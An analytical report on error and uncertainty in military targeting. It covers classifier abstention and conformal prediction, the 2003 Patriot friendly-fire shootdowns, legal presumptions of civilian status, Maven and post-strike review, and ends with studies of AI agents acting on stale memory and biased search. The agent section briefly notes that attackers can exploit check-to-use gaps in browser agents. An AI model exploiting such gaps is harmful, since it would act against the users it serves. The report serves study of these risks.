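Chow's rule also assumes that *p* is right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody knows these probabilities exactly in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of a threshold *p* is on. If the threshold is 80%, a classifier need not distinguish 88% from 96%.

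A 99% threshold is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 independent cases with no mistakes, and few armies can check that many similar targets on enemy territory.

### Letting a classifier decline

In selective classification, software answers only when it is confident enough and abstains otherwise. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

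| Coverage | Vehicles answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 60% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 40% | 400 | 4 | 1% |

These figures are invented but realistic. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv reached a 2% error rate at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, though they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

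When the network abstains, the hard cases go to people. At 60% coverage, it declines to classify 400 vehicles, which account for 88 of the 100 errors it would make if it classified every vehicle. Its best guess is therefore wrong for 22% of the vehicles people receive. If they simply accept that guess, the overall error rate returns to 10%.

The method depends on how well the network ranks its answers. An ideal ranking would put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, so this network could classify 900 vehicles without error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far real classifiers fall short of that ideal. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not close the gap. Averaging several networks helped more because it changed the order of the answers.

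The same researchers then tested classifiers under distribution shift, using artificial data and cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. The gap widened as the shift grew, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". A threshold that leaves 2% errors on data like the training set may therefore leave far more on data from elsewhere, because the network's most confident answers are no longer its most accurate.

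A developer can't solve the problem by having the system decline every case. *ShiftGuard* leaves the error rate undefined in that case, and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets it to infinity, so that a system that never answers can't be certified. If a targeting system sends every case to a person, the outcome depends on how well that person decides.

### Sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction lets a classifier answer with a set of labels, such as "tank or truck", and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Developers first take, say, 99 labelled images that they did not use in training. They score each image as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. They then sort the scores and note the 95th smallest, say 0.85.

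The set of possible labels for a new image includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the network rates a vehicle 60% tank, 30% truck and 10% bus, the set is "tank or truck", and the operator knows to look again. If it rates a vehicle 97% tank, the set contains only "tank".

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. So it has a 95% chance of being among the first 95, in which case the set includes the right label. This guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated, though the sets may be large.

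But 95% is an average over all cases, which can be misleading when the target is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles are rocket launchers and 990 are lorries. The guarantee allows about 50 sets to miss the truth. If all 50 misses are lorries that the system labels "launcher" and nothing else, and it labels the ten real launchers the same way, 50 of its 60 launcher reports are wrong. The guarantee does not prevent this base-rate problem.

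A newer method, conformal risk control, limits the average of a loss that developers choose, so they can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests using a loss that penalises abstentions as well as errors, which would bring the method close to Chow's rule.

### Why the guarantees fail under distribution shift

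The counting argument requires the old and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. They are not exchangeable if the old images show a desert and the new ones a snowfield. If 30% of the snow images score above 0.85, the sets contain the right label only 70% of the time, and nothing in the output shows this. The sets can also grow too large to help anyone decide.

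*Certify or Refuse* offers a partial remedy for covariate shift, where only the mix of images changes. Developers weight each labelled image by how common its kind is in the new place relative to the old one. The procedure then either certifies an error rate or issues no certificate.

Weighting can leave few useful images. Suppose 1% of the labelled images show snow, and every image in the new place does. Each snow image gets a weight of 100 and the rest get zero, so only 50 of 5,000 labelled images count. Even if the system makes no errors on those 50, its true error rate could plausibly be almost 6%. If none of the labelled images show snow, weighting can't be used at all. It also can't correct for concept shift, such as an enemy's use of captured tanks.

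These limits apply to more than one method. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) draws on earlier proofs to argue that, under arbitrary shift, a guarantee must either rest on assumptions about the shift or let the system decline to act in some cases. One line of research lets a system reject a whole new setting instead of judging each image separately. An air force might do the same by switching off a recogniser on arrival in a new country until someone has labelled a few hundred local images.

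*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* warns that a threshold can trade coverage for accuracy smoothly and still fail to reflect missing evidence. When cloud obscures a drone feed, an analyst would want the software to decline more often, but a threshold alone doesn't ensure that it will.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that classifies incoming objects by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, killing three people.

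The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF transponder and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen instantly.

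The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The developers had based the criteria on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The missing reply had two causes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the aircraft could not answer in the encrypted Mode 4. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew therefore had little information about other air traffic. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command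 report, adds that the operators were newly trained.

The crew and the software both counted silence as evidence of a missile. How strong that evidence is depends on how often friendly equipment fails. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy ballistic missiles at 4,000 to 1. As a rough illustration, take that as the starting odds and suppose that the flight path is 100 times as likely from a missile as from an aircraft. A missile never replies. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 1% of the time, silence multiplies the odds by another 100:

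odds of a missile = (1/4,000) × 100 × 100 = 2.5, or a probability of 71%.

If friendly aircraft fail to reply 10% of the time, silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by only 10, and the probability is 20%. A crew that valued its own lives and the airmen's equally would have a firing threshold of 50%, so it would fire in the first case but not in the second. The Defense Science Board gave no failure rate, but found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises.

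Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed, the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In Chow's terms, *K* was small at the start of that minute and rose steeply towards the end, so the best policy was to keep watching as long as the crew could still defend itself. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had included little about false alarms.

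In the other shootdown, a Patriot battery classified a US F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a reverse case, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriots are known to have fired at only 11 objects, nine ballistic missiles and these two aircraft, so 18% of their known targets were friendly.

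The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF, weak links between air-defence systems, and an operating method that was "largely automatic". That method would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which most fast objects are hostile and there is no time to check each one, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded operators' skill at following other air traffic.

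More operator control alone might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did decide to fire. The crew lacked independent information, and the British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. By May 2004, Britain was introducing an IFF check after take-off for every aircraft and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With those changes, a missing IFF reply is stronger evidence that an aircraft is not friendly. In the United States, the Board noted that Mode 4 had been known for years to perform poorly, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

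### What the law requires in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds more than 170 states but not the United States, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In case of doubt, they must consider a person a civilian and presume that a school, home or place of worship is not in military use. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says the duties to verify and to suspend also bind the US in Iran as customary law.

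The three rules have different triggers. The duty to verify applies from the outset, even if nobody has any doubts. The presumption applies only when there is doubt. The duty to suspend applies only once the mistake has become apparent, which requires more than doubt.

Nobody has settled how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) compares the standards in use. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the information has been assessed. US troops in Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. A 2013 US policy went beyond the law by requiring "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025) finds that states generally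 accept the presumption as customary law but disagree about its scope.

In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of lawyers' responses to a change in US policy, Michael Schmitt argues that there is no fixed threshold, and that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. This is close to the cost rule, in which a larger *M* lowers the threshold *C* / (*C* + *M*). Under Norway's manual, attackers similarly weigh the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

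However, a pure cost rule can permit attacks on people who are probably civilians. If *C* is 20 and the target is so important that *M* is 40, the threshold is 33%, and the attacker may strike someone who is twice as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, would forbid this. Haque requires at least a reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target, meaning that the evidence for this clearly outweighs the evidence against it. Above that minimum, the required certainty still varies with the stakes.

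A floor also has a practical advantage, because the people who want to strike a target are often the ones who estimate its value. A floor is hardest to defend in a case like the Patriot crew's, where the crew could die if they held fire at a 40% chance of a missile. When Britain and France ratified the treaty, they declared that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

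### The US position since 2023

The US Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, denied that there was a legal presumption of civilian status. The Defense Department reversed this position in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) sets out the new text, which requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

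Under the manual, attackers may strike "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out speculation. Being a man of military age is not enough to justify an attack, which would exclude one of the broadest targeting signatures attributed to US drone strikes. The suggested precautions include checking no-strike lists and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals.

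Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, also in Articles of War, objected that the change goes further than the treaty, because US troops must now start from a presumption even when they have no doubt. They feared that soldiers would hesitate. Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, thought the presumption loses value if nobody states how much information is needed to overcome it, according to a summary in Articles of War.

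Neither version of the presumption would clearly have protected the Minab school. The treaty's version applies only when there is doubt, and a target database that labels a building as part of a naval base creates none. Information that a building is military can override the US version, and the false label was such information. Neither version guards against a confident error in the world model, so protection depends mainly on the duty to verify. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) argues that using years-old data for a fixed site, when public satellite images showed the change, is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible to verify a target.

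The US manual treats measures against cognitive bias, such as red teams, as extra precautions that the law doesn't require. William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, replied in Articles of War that if an army knows that bias causes misidentification and that a measure reduces it, using that measure is part of the legal duty to verify. The argument is sound, but the experiments on red teams and structured analysis leave it unclear whether some of these measures work.

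Just Security still cited the revised paragraph as current in 2026, but the Pentagon has since removed much of what supported it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that helped to limit harm during operations. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. The presumption depends on somebody raising a doubt, so it is weaker when fewer people have that job.

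### Warnings and stops

A warning gives the user information but leaves every option open, while a stop prevents anyone from approving or carrying out the strike until some condition is met. The alerts about old Iranian target data before the Minab strike were warnings, and commanders went ahead despite them.

Many rules that forbid firing do not physically prevent it. According to Iran, the operator who shot down Flight 752 needed permission to fire and did not get it, but was still able to launch. Before the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy, an Israeli division commander had ruled out further strikes around aid convoys, but drone crews still fired on it.

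The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) describes targeting platforms as able to flag the age of data and prompt further checks. The software could make these checks mandatory by blocking an entry from being sent for approval until someone attaches a recent observation of the site.

The cost rule can help set the age limit. In the earlier illustration, each site has a 1% chance per year of changing its use. With *C* = 20, *M* = 1 and *K* = 0.2, looking again is the best choice once *p* drops below 99%, which takes about one year. After about five years, *p* is below 95%, and an attacker who can't look again should leave the site alone.

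Those limits are too strict if many changed sites are empty. If only a quarter of them hold civilians and hitting the others does no harm, the average *C* is 5 and the limit for a fresh look rises to about four years. The Minab entry relied on information about ten years old, so it would have failed either test. The delay would also have mattered little, because the building was a low priority and could not move.

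A stop that kept a battery from firing without confirmation from a second source might have spared the Tornado, but the battery's crew could be killed in a real attack when communications are down. Stops therefore suit planned strikes on fixed sites better than self-defence. Even for planned strikes, commanders will want an override for emergencies, which could require a more senior officer to give a reason and sign it.

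The condition for clearing a stop matters as much as the stop itself. If a reviewer can clear it by rereading the file and entering today's date, the stop adds delay but is otherwise no stronger than a warning. Clearing it should require a check that could reveal a change at the site, such as comparing a new image with the old one.

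## Review by people and by software, before and after a strike

A second check on a target adds protection only if it uses different evidence from the first, finishes before the strike, and can prevent it. Several past checks each failed on just one of these points. The reviewers who revalidated the Minab school as a target had years to check it, but they used the incorrect record. Headquarters at Bagram had access to the no-strike list that would have saved the Kunduz hospital, but only about a minute to consult it. An intelligence officer doubted the Belgrade target days before the bombing, but could not stop it.

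The chance that a check prevents a wrongful strike is the product of three probabilities: that the evidence reveals the error, that the reviewer finishes in time, and that someone then calls off the strike. If these were 90%, 50% and 50%, to use invented values, the check would have a 22.5% chance of preventing the strike. Perfect evidence would raise that chance only to 25%, while letting the reviewer block the strike would raise it to 45%.

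### When two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose that in training, each reviewer catches 90% of the errors that instructors plant in practice files. If the reviewers' misses are independent, two of them should miss only one error in 100. Now give them 100 real database entries that are wrong. In 80 of these, nothing in the file shows the error, because the site changed after an analyst wrote the entry. With *h* for the share of errors that the file hides and *m* for the chance that one reader misses a visible error, the share that *n* readers all miss is

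*h* + (1 − *h*) × *m*ⁿ.

| Who checks the 100 wrong entries | Wrong entries that still pass |
|---|---|
| One reader of the file | 82 |
| Two readers of the file | 80 |
| Ten readers of the file | 80 |
| One reader of the file and one person with a recent image | 25 |

The last row assumes that the image reveals 70% of the errors, whether or not the file shows them. A second reader of the same file removes about two wrong entries, while the person with the image removes 57. The training score is misleading here because instructors can plant only errors that a reader of the file could find.

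Looking at images takes time. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that after three weeks, the US campaign in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Spending half an hour on each of 400 targets would take 200 hours, which would require 25 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Ten reviewers would have 12 minutes per target. That is far more than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described for Lavender's suggestions, but it may not be enough to find a recent image and compare it with an old one. According to Klare, many analysts expect more errors as review time shrinks.

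### Experiments on automation bias

When software makes the first identification, the reviewer also has to be willing to disagree with it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

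After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds. They had ten seconds per picture in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, where parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation. Participants were told that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer.

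They did so 23% of the time. Among people advised by the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

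These figures are not rates of automation bias, because they include people who rightly dropped a wrong answer. Some of the wrong changes may also have been reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to accept advice, and nobody told the participants that the advice would often be wrong.

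Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good changes from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The analysis of errors covers only the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice.

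| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

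The paper treats the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, but that reading is doubtful. About half the advice was correct, so if cadets refused correct advice in 44.4% of all rounds, they refused it almost nine times in ten. The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. In many of the supposed refusals, the cadet had therefore probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

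Neither experiment had real stakes. Although ten seconds is a short time to judge a picture, the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, while a targeting team may work through hundreds of proposals on a night shift. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of misplaced trust when automation is consistently accurate. A targeting system that is usually right could therefore produce more misplaced trust than the experiments did.

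The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software raised no alert. Investigators reportedly found this kind of error in the Minab case, where some users expected Maven to flag old records and took no action when it didn't. Nobody has measured how often trained officers make such errors.

Even the cadets' 8.3% is close to a best case, because the correct answer was visible in the picture. A reviewer who sees only a false database entry has nothing to check the software's recommendation against. West Point cadets are also a select group, whereas Maven has roughly 80,000 users, according to a CSIS estimate based on Palantir's growth claims. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, in which case an individual's good judgement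 would help little.

### Fewer people to check

Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon set up a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response to gather separate evidence about civilians. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it, including roughly 30 at a central office near the Pentagon. Before an operation, they were to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and update the no-strike list. Afterwards, they were to assess reports of harm and put the lessons into training.

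Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of this work had ended, and that most commands had at most one adviser left. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The Associated Press's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) reports that Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number. Both accounts could be true if the command had refilled some posts by the time Hawkins spoke.

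Most of the evidence for the cuts comes from people who lost their jobs or opposed the policy, but few dispute the overall direction. Congress wrote the central office into law, so the Pentagon can't formally close it. Wes Bryant, who worked there, says it has no mission or budget. Work on the no-strike lists stopped along with the other work.

The programme's critics argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight would make commanders slower to adapt an operation. The first argument is weakened by Minab, Kunduz and Kabul, where procedures existed but did not protect civilians. The second is stronger when the target may escape than when it is a building.

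A full team might not have saved the school. Bryant remembers the no-strike lists being out of date before the cuts, when the programme was still growing. But ten people could have reviewed 1,000 first-day targets, at half an hour per target, in just over six working days, and former staff say that planning to protect civilians would have begun months before the war. Half an hour would probably have been plenty of time to find the school, because a simple web search turned it up.

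### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Larry Lewis has long argued that armies could use AI to protect civilians as well as to find targets. Lewis and Ilachinski's 2022 study for CNA proposed tools that look for civilians the attackers have missed. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that software that only copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. He also said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

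One of the simplest such features would compare every target's coordinates with public maps. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are schools or clinics, and the software flags 80% of these along with 5% of the other targets. That makes 16 correct flags and 49 false ones, a precision of about 25%. This would be far too low for a system that chooses whom to attack, but here a false flag only leads to an unnecessary check. If an analyst needs perhaps an hour to check each flag, 65 hours of work would find 16 of the 20 protected sites.

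An enemy could label an arms depot as a school on a public map, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic veto. Public maps also have gaps, so the absence of a flag does not prove that a site is unprotected. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, but only if they are in its data, so a school missing from the data looks the same on the screen as a place with no school.

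After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) presents the company's new focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. The functions may still be useful, but a commercial or political motive is a reason to want an outside test, and none is public. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in Iran.

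Such a test would be fairly easy to design. Evaluators could take several hundred sites whose use is known, including some whose use has changed since the database entry, and count how many changes the software finds and how often it raises a false alarm. They should also compare analysts who have the software with analysts who don't. If analysts find 60% of outdated entries on their own, a function that finds 50% would reduce the number found if it led them to stop looking. Any flaw in the software would also affect every target it processes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence.

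The closest thing to an independent assessment of Maven covers its early use in Somalia, where the US introduced Maven's vision models in December 2017. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the investigation. The last row is civilian deaths divided by strikes.

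| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. With only 64 strikes in the earlier period, the rise from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance. The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and strikes there no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty.

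The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused more deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did. It does suggest that Maven didn't greatly reduce deaths, unless the looser rules would otherwise have caused many more. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, but outsiders can't do this because the US rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Even the total number of strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

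### Finding out what a strike hit

Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without an investigation after a strike, a mistake stays on record as a success. An investigation can compare what the attackers believed with what was there. If the belief was false, analysts can correct the record, search for other records from the same source, and count the error against the procedure that produced it.

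Official reviews miss most of the harm to civilians. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq after ISIS had lost control there. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition's own data implied about one in 157, a rate 31 times lower. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters could find no ISIS target nearby.

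Part of that gap may arise because the reporters surveyed towns and a city district, where a bomb is more likely to kill civilians than in open desert, while the coalition's figure covered all of Iraq. ISIS may also have used some buildings without the neighbours knowing. But these explanations seem unlikely to account for a factor of 31, given that military investigators almost never visited a site.

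The undercount also makes it hard to tell whether a new tool works. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes with its old software and 1,000 with a new version that halves the share of strikes killing civilians, from 20% to 10%. Investigators who visited every site would find 200 strikes that killed civilians with the old version and 100 with the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. An official count that records one in 31 would include about six and three. If the two versions were equally dangerous, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

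The official death count can even make the worse tool look safer. If new software lets an army strike places that its soldiers and outside reporters never reach, fewer deaths will be recorded.

Commanders' reluctance to accept bad news adds to the problem. ProPublica quotes a RAND analysis of the battle for Raqqa, in Syria, which found that military leaders "too often waved off reports of civilian casualties". Bryant said every command's first response was to deny having killed civilians.

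An early case came in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

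If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people then misidentified the men in it. This would have been a valuable early lesson, suggesting that better detection can lead to more misidentifications if nobody improves how people identify what the software detects. The military has no reason to learn this while the official finding stands.

Review can work when a commander wants it to. According to Bryant's notes, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at strikes that had wrongly killed civilians and used the findings to change procedures. ProPublica adds that outsiders found some of the new civilian-protection policies hard to verify. No published figures show whether Bradley's changes reduced harm.

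*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, points out that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran that the commentary counts. An audit could examine a random sample of them. If 5% of the strikes hit misidentified targets, a sample of 300 would normally be enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The sample would have to include strikes that the military recorded as successes, since a complaint-based system never examines a mistake that nobody reports. US investigators can't visit most of the sites, but they could compare each target's label with recent commercial images, public maps, and the names of the dead that groups such as Airwars collect.

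## AI agents that act on uncertain perception

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, observes, plans, and acts through software tools or a machine. Its world model consists of the text it is processing, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and what the network learned in training. Any of these can be wrong, just as a target database can. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often agents act on outdated information, stick with a wrong first guess, and answer when they should decline. Researchers have published less evidence on agents that misread unfamiliar scenes, and the clearest case comes from driverless cars.

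### Stale memory

A language model retains nothing between conversations unless other software stores it, so developers often give agents a searchable collection of notes. The software typically fetches notes whose meaning is close to the current question. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to manage stale notes, explains that this isn't enough because an outdated note can still be highly relevant to the question, so the search returns it.

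Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 cases in which a user states a new fact that cancels an old one, without mentioning the old one. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have just broken a leg. The researchers hid each pair of facts in a long history of unrelated conversations. They then asked the model whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did (such as a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides daily), and made another that depended on the new fact (such as a commuting plan for the week). The best model got 55.2% of the 1,200 questions right.

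Models often accepted an outdated fact when the question assumed it. The people who revalidated the Minab school as a target were in a similar position, because their record already described the building as military. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the models tested, so the best score today may well be higher.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) distinguishes between retrieving the right information and using it. In the hardest tasks, the memory software retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. This is a failure rate of 45%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because there were so few episodes. Better retrieval barely changed this rate. These failures differ from the one at Minab, where the analyst's correction never reached the people planning the strike.

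The study also corrupted some memories with outdated values, which most clearly harmed an agent with a hybrid memory design. There was weaker evidence that a language model used to extract facts for storage let in bad records that a rigid text-matching rule had rejected. If that result holds up, a more flexible way of filling a database may also let in more errors.

### A state that changes after the check

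An agent can also check something correctly but act after it has changed. For example, it might find a meeting room free and book it after someone else has taken it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A similar failure can occur in targeting when a family walks into a building after a drone crew has checked it for civilians.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office tasks, such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings, that each needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read some state of the world and a later one depended on that state being unchanged. Each of these tasks created an opportunity for error, though in most real runs nothing would change between the two calls. In the workplace-chat tasks, the interval averaged 1.7 seconds, and the agent spent most of it interpreting the first result.

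A web page can change after an AI agent plans a click but before it clicks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, later work also found this gap in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, and showed that attackers could exploit it on many real websites.

### Staying with an early hypothesis

What a search agent reads first can steer its conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a search tool that always returned the same results for the same query, and let them choose what to search for and which results to open. When the document supporting a wrong candidate came first in the results, nearly all the models adopted that candidate more often.

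The researchers also gave some agents a record of unsuccessful work at the start. Those agents tended to continue with the same approach, and the extra text they had to process did not fully explain this. Other agents received a wrong hypothesis from the user at the start. In one example, an agent with this false hint and an agent without it both opened the evidence against it but gave different answers. The strike team in Kabul began with a similar hint, a report that the attackers would use a white Corolla.

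An agent can introduce bias when it chooses which evidence to gather, before it interprets any. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies how models make this choice, building on an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. People were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and proposed other triples to discover the rule. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might test only triples like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, get a yes each time, and never find out that any rising sequence fits. An agent asked whether a man is a smuggler could make the same mistake by searching only for his name beside the word "smuggling".

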